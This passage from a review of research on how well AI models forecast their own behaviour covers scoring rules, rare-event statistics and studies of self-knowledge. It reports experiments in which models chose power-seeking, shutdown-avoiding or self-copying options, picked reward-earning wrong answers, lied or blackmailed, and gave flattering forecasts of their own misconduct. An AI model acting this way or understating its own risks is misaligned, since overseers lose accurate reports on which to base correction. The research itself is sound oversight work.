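They define skill as the model's score minus the reference's score, not as a ratio. In the 100-task example, the difference would be −0.05 for the stated forecasts and +0.04 after recalibration, compared with ratios of −0.21 and +0.16. The two definitions can also weight tasks very differently. Suppose a model scores 0.97 where the reference scores 0.95, and 0.70 where the reference scores 0.50. The ratio is 0.40 in both cases, because the model eliminates 40% of the reference's errors, but the differences are 0.02 and 0.20. An average of differences therefore depends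 mostly on tasks where the reference does badly.

Of the 18 models Zeng and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at +0.147. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3-8B averaged +0.108, while Llama 3.3 70B, with nearly nine times as many parameters, averaged +0.056. Rewording five of the question types for six leading models made little difference, changing the average score by at most 0.02.

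The averages make the models look better than they were, because the reference for the two free-text questions is zero, which should be easy to beat. For example, changing a number in a mathematics problem will usually change the answer, and always predicting the most common answer to a multiple-choice question will sometimes be right. On these two questions, Qwen3-8B had a skill of +0.489 (predicting its output) and +0.572 (proposing edits). Its average skill on the other seven question types, where the reference is a real rule, was −0.013.

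### What training added

Zeng and colleagues then trained three models on self-prediction questions using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. The training questions came from about 100 other datasets. The average skill of all three models rose on the benchmark, but the picture changes if we leave out the two free-text questions:

| Model | All nine types, before | All nine types, after | Seven types, before | Seven types, after |
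|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | +0.092 | −0.104 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.108 | +0.120 | −0.013 | −0.002 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.080 | +0.127 | −0.027 | −0.001 |

On the seven question types with a real rule as the reference, training brought the models up to the level of the rule but not above it. This is probably because a model that can't tell cases apart earns the most reward by learning the typical answer. Results from training on a single question type fit this explanation. After training only on how likely an edit was to change its output, Llama improved from −0.110 to −0.014 on that question, and GPT-OSS from −0.048 to +0.006.

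Part of the improvement came from better formatting. The benchmark gives the worst possible score to an answer its software can't read, and the training rewarded readable answers. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better content accounted for 88% of the rise in raw score for Qwen, but only 45% for Llama and 38% for GPT-OSS.

In one clear exception to the pattern, all three models beat the rule after training at choosing which of three edits was most likely to change their answers, by between 0.07 and 0.11. They had therefore learned something about particular edits, although the researchers found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves over models predicting each other. Skill near zero on the probability questions doesn't prove that the forecasts were uninformative, because miscalibration can cancel out resolution, as it did in the 100-task example.

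### When the event hardly ever happens

The acts an overseer most wants to know about may be very rare. An AI agent might delete a user's files without permission once in 100 tasks, or once in a million. Testing may produce no examples, which is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

If the true rate of an event is 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So seeing no events in 300 trials is still compatible with a rate near 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without an event rule out rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an event.

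Skill scores also break down if no event occurs in the test sample. The sample's base rate is then zero, so a reference that forecasts the base rate has a perfect Brier score of zero, and the skill formula divides by zero. A model that always forecast 0% would also have a perfect Brier score, while one that correctly forecast a 1% risk would have a slightly worse one.

Even with plenty of data, the Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases but forecasts 0.1%. Its expected Brier score is worse than that of a correct forecast by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The corresponding loss under the logarithmic score is

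0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014.

The two scores have different scales, so it helps to compare each loss with the expected score of a correct forecast:

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast of 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| Extra loss from forecasting 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| Extra loss as a share of the correct forecast's score | 0.8% | 25% |

The Brier score penalises a forecast of 0.1% when the true probability is 1% as much as a forecast of 50.9% when the true probability is 50%, because both are wrong by 0.9 percentage points. For an overseer, the first error is much more serious, since misconduct will happen ten times as often as forecast. The logarithmic score penalises the first error about 87 times as heavily as the second.

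For rare events, the logarithmic score also penalises forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high. If the true rate is 0.1% and the forecast is 1%, the extra loss is about 0.007. If the true rate is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%, it is about 0.014. The Brier score gives the same extra loss in both cases.

These properties make the logarithmic score the better choice for comparing forecasts of rare misconduct. But if an event occurs after a forecast of zero, the average score becomes infinite, as with the Korean agency's solar flare forecasts. A model that can state only whole percentages will often have to choose between 0% and 1%, so the question should allow smaller probabilities, for example by asking "one in how many cases?", and rule out zero.

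We would need about 1,100 trials with the logarithmic score, or about 2,000 with the Brier score, for the correct forecast's average advantage to reach twice its standard error. If misconduct occurred in 1% of trials, we would expect only about 11 cases in the 1,100 trials and about 20 in the 2,000.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Forecasts should not be judged only on the few important cases. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if only disasters count, the best strategy is always to predict disaster. Investigators would create this problem if, after an incident, they judged a model only on whether it had given a warning.

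Their example from public life is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012, after a trial over the lack of a warning, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A seismologist who had warned of an earthquake every week would have looked better in such a trial, but nobody could have used the warnings.

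Lerch and colleagues also demonstrate the problem with a simulation in which a quantity is partly predictable. One forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it exactly. Another always forecasts the long-run average, and a third, the "extremist", adds a large constant to the first forecaster's numbers. Their mean squared errors were as follows:

| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
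|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster is by far the worst overall but scores best on the extreme cases. This effect disappears if the quantity is highly predictable, because the best forecaster then predicts the extremes too. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, as rare misconduct probably is.

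A milder form of the same mistake is to give extra weight to cases where the event occurred. Suppose a Brier score counts those cases *w* times. A forecaster who believes the event has probability *p* then gets the best expected score by reporting *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*) instead of *p*. If *p* is 1% and *w* is 99, the best report is 50%.

Researchers can accidentally reward inaccurate forecasts by building a balanced test set. If misconduct occurs in 1% of real cases but half of the test cases, a model that always forecasts 1% has a Brier score of 0.49, while one that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 (lower is better). Researchers can correct for this by weighting each case without misconduct according to how many similar cases they left out.

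Zeng and colleagues deliberately balanced their training data, so that edits changed Llama's answer in 42.5% of the examples for the yes-or-no question. A model may learn this rate and then forecast too many changes when most edits don't change the answer.

Selecting cases by forecast, however, does not bias the check. An overseer can examine every case in which the model forecast a risk of misconduct above 10% and count how often misconduct followed. In any group chosen this way, honest forecasts should on average match the observed frequency, apart from noise.

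If the outcome is a quantity, such as the money an agent loses, a score can emphasise extremes and still be proper. One such score adds up the Brier scores for a series of yes-or-no events, such as a loss above $1,000 or above $10,000, and gives more weight to the higher thresholds. It uses every case, including those without a loss. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a score of this kind ranked the best possible forecaster first again and the extremist last.

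It is less clear whether these weighted scores are worth using. In most of their simulations, Lerch and colleagues found them no better than ordinary scores at detecting which of two forecasters was superior. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in reply that they help if only part of the range matters, for example when a forecaster is good at predicting large losses but poor at predicting small ones. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a similar method for single-number forecasts, which also scores the competing forecasters on the same set of events.

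### Estimating rare behaviour from small tests

A test that finds no misconduct can still provide information about the risk. Two prompts may both produce safe responses in a test, even though one has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences in probability to estimate how a model will behave over far more prompts than they test.

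For each prompt, the researchers measure the "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's response will show the behaviour in question. They can sometimes calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful text. Otherwise they sample many responses to the same prompt and count how many show the behaviour.

The researchers then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. For example, the riskiest prompt in 100 might typically have an elicitation probability of 0.1% (10⁻³), and the riskiest in 1,000 one of 1% (10⁻²). The exponent then shrinks in size by a third, from −3 to −2. The researchers assume it will keep shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in prompts, which gives about 4.6% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the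 ten highest values in the test.

The theory of extreme values gives some reason to expect this pattern. Jones and colleagues compared forecasts based on it with those from a simpler method, which transforms the elicitation probabilities for all the prompts, fits a bell curve to them and reads the extremes off the curve. Some tests concerned instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and others concerned misaligned actions. In the tests of misaligned actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that give the model its role, and counted how many system prompts made the model favour the misaligned option.

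| What they forecast | Typical error, trend in the extremes | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous instructions | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability, dangerous instructions | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | Factor of 11 | Factor of 13,000 |

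A minority of very bad forecasts raises the average error to a factor of 50. In the same tests, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it was less likely to give false reassurance.

Small probabilities matter because they add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single prompt was very dangerous. With 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts of the combined risk were typically wrong by a factor of 20, compared with about 300 for the bell curve.

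These forecasts come from outside researchers rather than the model itself, but they provide a demanding reference for self-forecasts of rare behaviour. If a model predicts that it would take some harmful action once in 10,000 cases, we can ask whether its estimate is closer to the truth than an extrapolation from 1,000 test prompts. Beating a rule that always predicts "never" would be much less impressive.

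The extrapolation relies on the ten highest values, so a different sample of prompts can change the result considerably. The researchers checked it only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, while a widely used model may handle billions of prompts. The extrapolation also assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the test, but attackers can make this false by adapting to the model's defences.

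## Whether accurate forecasts come from self-knowledge

A model may forecast its own behaviour accurately using only cues in the prompt or general knowledge of language models, just as outside researchers can forecast its rare behaviour without asking it anything. Alternatively, the model may have information about itself that others lack, which researchers call privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, states the hypothesis that a model interpreting itself can, with the right questioning, use internal variables and intermediate computations that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour.

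### From predicting itself to knowing itself

Suppose a model forecasts that under pushback it will abandon 40% of its correct answers in philosophy and 10% in mathematics, and tests confirm both figures. Before concluding that the forecasts came from self-knowledge, we need to establish several more things, most of which we can test by comparing the forecasts with a suitable reference forecast.

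| What has to be true | Reference forecast that tests it |
|---|---|
| The forecasts distinguish between cases | The base rate |
| Others could not forecast as well from the same information | Another model given the same information |
| The forecasts describe this model in particular | The same question about AI agents in general |
| The forecasts capture behaviour that other models do not share | Other models' measured behaviour |

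If another model arrives at 40% and 10% from the same exam questions, the information was probably in the questions. If the original model gives the same figures for AI agents in general, they may reflect how its training text portrays AI assistants. If every model backs down more often in philosophy, their average behaviour will also predict this model's behaviour, so only the differences between models can show whether this one has any self-knowledge.

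A model could pass all four tests without observing its own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to choose between options using random weights for the options' attributes. The models' reports of these weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the reports did not come from common sense. But fine-tuning might have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later retrieved like any other learned fact.

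### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) presented the first strong evidence for privileged access in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict features of their own replies. For example, a model that would continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked for the second letter of its continuation. They also asked models whether their next number would be even, or whether they would choose the option that brought in more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

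Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on six datasets not used in training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This improvement could have come entirely from the examples, so the researchers also trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first. If the examples supplied all the useful information, the two models should have predicted the first about equally well. Instead, each model was better at predicting itself:

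| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Testing both directions matters because one model may be the better predictor. That would increase its advantage on its own behaviour and reduce the other model's advantage by the same amount, so averaging the two advantages cancels the effect. The advantages are 16.7 and 12.8 percentage points, which average about 15. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

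Binder and colleagues also checked calibration by sampling 20 replies to each prompt and comparing how often each feature appeared with how often the model predicted it. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, not its probability. When Llama had to predict the second letter of an animal it would name, the average deviation was 23.0 without training, 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, and 21.3 after cross-prediction training, in which a model learns to predict another model's behaviour. This suggests that the self-trained model used information about its range of possible replies that was not in its training examples, although the effect was weaker for Llama on other features.

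In another experiment, the researchers changed the behaviour of a self-trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The model was therefore doing more than repeating what it had learned about its earlier behaviour.

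Binder and colleagues suspect that the model internally computes the start of its reply and then extracts the requested feature from it. That would fit the limits they found. The models had difficulty predicting features that depend on a long output, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The training also didn't consistently improve their results on tests of self-knowledge less closely related to the training task.

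### Similarity and general ability

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so each may predict the other poorly for reasons unrelated to introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research showing that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. A model is most similar to itself, and the research found no self-prediction advantage beyond what this similarity would produce.

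A near-copy of the target model would be a stricter comparison than an unrelated model. If the copy predicted the target's behaviour just as well, the target would have no information that the copy lacked. Both might still produce their forecasts by running nearly the same internal computation, and whether that counts as self-knowledge depends partly on how we define the term.

Later comparisons have often failed to find the advantage. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to forecast how likely an edit to a prompt was to change an output, then tested each on both models' behaviour. The Qwen model predicted the Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did. An own-model advantage did appear on the same type of question with another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on the forecaster's general ability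 as on which model's behaviour it is forecasting. However, a strong forecaster can outperform a weaker model that has some self-knowledge, so Qwen's better result on Llama does not prove that Llama had no self-knowledge.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested more natural behaviour. An AI investigator looked for odd responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

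The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's. After this training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8 had no such training and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, but its AUROC on new examples was within 0.03 of those of two Qwen models trained to predict their own behaviour.

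*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite for explanations. Other models could predict a model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from explanations by models of other families, even stronger ones. Access to their own written reasoning might have helped some models, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning, had an advantage too. Since the other explanations all came from different families, similarity could still explain part of the difference.

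The evidence is no more consistent for other kinds of self-description. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical match their own word probabilities no better than they match other models', and it describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, no better than they predicted other models'.

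### Nine kinds of behaviour

An overseer often wants to know how frequently a model will do something across many situations, which is harder to predict than a letter in its next reply. Blandfort and Pawar carried out the broadest test of such forecasts. Their nine evaluations covered:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- use of forbidden tools under pressure
- accuracy on exam questions
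- giving way to pushback
- picking wrong answers that earn more points
- breaking an airline's policy at a customer's request
- handing airline customers over to a human
- lying under pressure
- serious misconduct, such as blackmail

The study tested twelve model entries. Six were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with reasoning on and off.

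Each evaluation measured a rate in several conditions, such as the share of correct answers abandoned in each exam subject. The researchers calculated the correlation between forecast and measured rates across conditions, then averaged it over models and evaluations. A correlation of 1 means the measured rates rise in a straight line with the forecasts, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

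| What the forecaster receives | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Forecast from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models' average answer about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | not tested | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, given the same rates) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models' average answer about themselves) |
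| Other models' measured rates | not applicable | not applicable | +0.53 (their average) |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact questions, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance, so there was no sign that the self-question worked better or worse than the generic one.

Some of these comparisons give the outside source an advantage. Averaging several models' answers removes some of their individual errors, which could explain part of the +0.35. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared each model's answers separately with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 might likewise have had an advantage in reading a record of past behaviour. But when six models read both their own records and each other's,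 they forecast their own behaviour and each other's about equally well, with correlations of +0.24 and +0.25.

### How much a model could know

A low correlation can also come from noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true rates average 50% across subjects, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and researchers estimate each rate from 20 questions. Chance would produce about a third of the variance in the measured rates. Even a forecaster who knew every true rate would have an expected correlation of only about 0.81 with the measured rates.

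Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the noise ceiling and estimate it by simulating repeated measurements. They left out 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation. In nine, the model never showed the behaviour, so there was no variation to forecast. In the other six, the ceiling was below about 0.71, which means noise outweighed real variation. In the remaining combinations, self-forecasts based on the exact questions typically reached 27% of the ceiling, so noise was not the main problem.

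The models might also behave so similarly that there is little for each to know about itself in particular. To estimate how much there is, Blandfort and Pawar use

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's measured rates and other models' average rates, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. About 44% of the variation that researchers could measure reliably would then be specific to that model. This is an upper limit on what the model could report, and it depends on which other models are in the comparison.

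The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because the same subjects were hard for nearly every model, so failing to find self-knowledge there is little evidence that models lack it. The share was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's policy, but that test had only seven conditions. The forecasters also saw only the start of each long conversation, so they may have failed because such conversations are hard to predict.

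Demographic bias is a fairer test. The share was about 0.76, and each decision was a single reply to a question that the forecasters had seen in full. The models' forecasts about themselves had a correlation of +0.26 with their behaviour. Their forecasts about AI agents in general also had a correlation of +0.26, and the average of other models' forecasts about themselves had one of +0.29. Asking a model about itself therefore gave no advantage, even though there was plenty to know about each model.

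### The signal that remains

Other models' measured behaviour had the highest correlation, at +0.53. Requiring a model to beat that figure is too strict a test of self-knowledge, because a model could have information about what is distinctive about itself and still forecast poorly overall for lack of the measurements that go into that average.

Blandfort and Pawar instead calculated a partial correlation. They removed the part of both the forecasts and the behaviour that other models' average behaviour could predict, then correlated what was left. When models forecast their own behaviour from a description, the partial correlation was +0.04, which could easily be due to chance. When they were given the exact questions, it was +0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.05 to +0.20. Most of this correlation came from forecasts of demographic bias (+0.15) and of giving way to pushback (+0.21).

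A small signal therefore remained after shared behaviour was removed. It may include some self-knowledge, but it may also include any useful information in the questions that other models' average rates did not capture.

A sharper test compares the rate a model predicts for itself with the rate it predicts for AI agents in general. If its forecasts come from self-knowledge, a model that predicts a higher rate for itself should also have a higher measured rate than other models. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, the correlation between these two differences ranged from −0.03 to +0.05 across four versions of the test, and every confidence interval included zero.

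The models might have known more than they were willing to say. On four of the evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar tried to make admissions easier with a method from opinion surveys. They gave the model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would show, then repeated the question with the sensitive behaviour left off the list. The difference between the two counts gives an estimate for the sensitive behaviour without the model admitting to it. These estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar still caution that their methods cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

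### The flattering shift

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted more favourable results than they did for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher with a description and 2 points higher with the questions. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than the comparisons they planned in advance.

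Blandfort and Pawar suggest that asking "would you" prompts models to state a policy, such as "I would not", while asking about AI agents in general prompts them to estimate a frequency. In the follow-up, 72% of the models' answers about themselves from a description were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents in general.

A correlation cannot detect a shift like this because it measures association, not reliability. Suppose a model forecasts rates of 5%, 10% and 15% for three situations, and the measured rates are 40%, 60% and 80%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the forecasts are on average 50 percentage points too low.

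Blandfort and Pawar therefore also report the errors in the forecasts themselves:

| Forecast | Average of forecast minus measured rate | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| About itself, from a description | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| About AI agents in general, from a description | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| About itself, with the exact questions | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| About AI agents in general, with the exact questions | −0.02 | 0.24 |
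| Other models' average measured rate | −0.01 | 0.18 |

They recommend the generic question with the exact test items as the best-calibrated way to ask. It removed most of the average understatement, but individual forecasts were no closer to the measured rates.

A model's flattering forecast about itself can be closer to its measured behaviour than its forecast for AI agents in general. The models forecast, from a description, how often AI agents in general would pick wrong answers that earn more points. These forecasts were 31 percentage points above the models' own measured rates, while their forecasts for themselves were only 2 percentage points too low.

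### Studies with more positive results

Other studies have found that models have some self-knowledge, or at least that their self-reports predict their behaviour. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used a "Delegate Game" instead of self-reports. A model could answer each question itself or hand it to a teammate whose record it had seen. A model with useful information about its own ability should hand over the questions it would get wrong.

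Ackerman controlled for signs of difficulty that anyone could see, such as a question's topic and length. After these controls, the correlation between a model's decisions and its earlier correctness was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets, though often statistically significant. Decisions correlated more strongly with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the possible answers, at nearly 0.5 for the best model.

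This is some evidence that the models used an internal signal of confidence. But the main analysis did not control for other models' measured accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest this omission is important, because other models' average accuracy across exam subjects correlated at +0.83 with a given model's.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, compared models' predictions of themselves with their predictions of each other, without any fine-tuning. One task was to predict a particular word among the first ten of a reply. Another was to predict, without reasoning, what a model would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Across these and two less direct tasks, the models generally predicted themselves better than their peers predicted them (*p* = 0.021). The researchers chose open-ended tasks on which different models respond differently.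 This gives a model more to know about itself, but it also makes the comparison vulnerable to the objection about similarity.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found that self-reports did predict behaviour. They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a specific task, then observed the models performing it. They correlated each model's answers with its behaviour across variations in sampling settings, instructions and questionnaire.

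| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Giving way to social pressure | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation over the first three tasks was +0.40, about as high as in similar research on people. But the model's earlier answers were still in its context and could affect its later behaviour. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The correlation mostly remained for honesty but disappeared for social pressure. For implicit bias, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more biased behaviour in both settings.

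Blandfort and Pawar also cite *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (Slama and colleagues, 2026) among studies that find that a model's stated preferences or values predict its behaviour in particular settings. They object that this line of research lacks a reference forecast made without consulting the model. Without one, a correct prediction could come from general knowledge of AI assistants.

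### Why the studies disagree

The clearest difference is in what the models had to predict. Binder and colleagues asked about a feature of one reply to a prompt that the model could see. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that the network may already compute something close to that reply as it reads the prompt, so training may only need to teach it to report the result. They suggest that a rate across hundreds of situations, however, may not exist anywhere in the network while it processes a single question. This hypothesis fits their finding that training like Binder's improved models' predictions of single replies but hardly changed their forecasts of rates.

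A model may also predict itself well without any stored knowledge about itself, because it processes a question the same way when forecasting as when answering. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's checks, models saw exam questions and forecast how well another named model would do on them. The forecasts correlated more with the forecaster's own accuracy (+0.28) than with the named model's (+0.21). The models seem to have based their forecasts partly on how hard they found the questions themselves. If they did the same when predicting their own performance, they would appear to have self-knowledge.

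Forecast accuracy also depends on the prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues found that answers to questions about a specific task predicted behaviour within a conversation, while answers to a standard questionnaire on broad personality traits did not. Blandfort and Pawar's forecasts improved from +0.04 to +0.24 when they replaced a description of the situation with the exact questions. Poor results from vague questions and good results within one conversation are therefore both weak evidence about whether a model has self-knowledge.

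Training and model size may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Binder and colleagues got their clearest results from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B after training them extensively on their own behaviour. The teams led by Zeng and Karvonen trained much smaller models for their cross-model tests, and asked them about the effects of prompt edits instead of simple features of a reply. Size alone does not seem to be enough, since Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in self-reports from small models to frontier ones (estimated difference +0.02, confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17). The interval is wide enough that a moderate improvement remains possible.

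### Useful forecasts without self-knowledge

A model's forecasts of its own behaviour can be useful without self-knowledge. If a model gives a lower chance of success to the tasks it later fails, an engineer can use the forecasts to decide which tasks to check, even if the model is only recognising tasks that are hard for every AI system. In that case, the engineer may do as well by asking another model, or better by looking up how similar models performed.

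A model's self-knowledge would be most valuable where models behave differently from each other and nobody has measured that model's behaviour. The airline-policy test comes close to that situation. Other models' average behaviour was no guide to a given model's (correlation −0.09). The models' forecasts about themselves reached only +0.11, so someone who needed to know when a particular model would break the policy would have had to test it.

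## Forecasts revised while a task is under way

An overseer can ask for new forecasts while an agent works on a task, when there is more evidence than at the start and still time to stop the agent or call in a person. A series of forecasts can have faults that a single forecast can't, and some of these show up before anyone knows the outcome.

### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between a forecast and the outcome. The US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast for each storm every six hours, giving its expected position and wind speed at eight lead times from 12 to 120 hours. Forecasts usually get worse as the lead time grows, so weather services score each lead time separately. The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* gives these average errors in the forecast positions of north-west Pacific storms:

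| Lead time (hours) | 48 | 72 | 96 | 120 | 144 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in 2025 (km) | 106 | 156 | 270 | 477 | 677 | 871 |
| Average error, 2020–24 (km) | 121 | 191 | 297 | 421 | 554 | 661 |

The 2025 forecasts were better than usual at lead times of two to four days and worse than usual at longer ones. An average across all these lead times would have shown a worse year than usual and hidden the improvement at two to four days.

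Lead time also matters because people need time to act. An evacuation typically requires a decision two to three days ahead. *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, a study of hurricane forecasts from 2014 to 2018, found that some places that must decide that early can reduce their false alarm rate by more than 10% for every six hours they cut from the notice they need.

An AI agent's lead time is harder to state, because nobody knows in advance how many steps an attempt will take. Researchers either count the steps taken before each forecast, or wait until the attempt is over and calculate what share of it those steps made up.

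### A test for drift

Weather services also revise their forecasts of a single event as it approaches. *Efficient probability sequences* (Regnier, 2014) lists the hurricane centre's daily probabilities that Hurricane Sandy would bring tropical-storm-force winds to New York in the 24 hours from the morning of 29 October 2012. From 25 October, the probabilities were 14%, 31%, 42%, 80% and 92%, and winds of that strength did reach New York.

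Forecasts of an event that does happen have to rise in the end, so the steady rise doesn't by itself show that the forecasters should have raised them sooner. A fault would show only over many storms, if the forecasts tended to move in a predictable direction.

Suppose an agent is partway through 100 tasks and gives each a 60% chance of success, which is correct given what it knows, and 60 of them will succeed. A little later, 50 look promising, and 40 of those will succeed. The other 50 look poor, and 20 of those will succeed. The right forecasts are now 80% for the first group and 40% for the second. The average must still be 60%, because the new information divides the tasks into groups without changing how many will succeed.

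In general, let *Y* be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *h*_t be everything known at step *t*. If every forecast is the true probability, *p*_t = *P*(*Y* = 1 | *h*_t), then

E[*p*_(t+1) | *h*_t] = *p*_t.

An agent's current forecast should equal the expected value of its next one. If its forecast is 60% now and its expected forecast an hour later is 50%, it already has reason to lower the current forecast to 50%.

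Statisticians call a series with this property a martingale. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) uses the martingale as the standard for how forecasts should evolve, whether they come from a neural network or a spreadsheet.

Regnier derives testable consequences. Revisions should average zero, both overall and among cases that start from the same forecast, and a rise in the forecast should not make another rise more likely. The economist William Nordhaus, who proposed similar tests in 1987 for forecasts of single numbers, observed that "efficient forecasts appear jagged" because they reflect new information immediately.

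These checks don't require outcomes, which helps when outcomes arrive late or cost a lot to establish. They can also find faults that scores don't reveal. Regnier constructs two forecasting systems that each issue an early and a late forecast. Both are reliable at each stage, with Brier scores of 0.24 early and 0.16 late. But in the second system, the late forecasts average only 44% after an early forecast of 60%.

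That drift means that the late forecasts don't use all the information in the early ones. When the late forecast is 80%, the event always happens if the early forecast was 60%, but only 72% of the time if it was 40%. Using both forecasts improves the late Brier score to 0.149. *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times* applied similar methods to real hurricane and election forecasts and found room for improvement in both.

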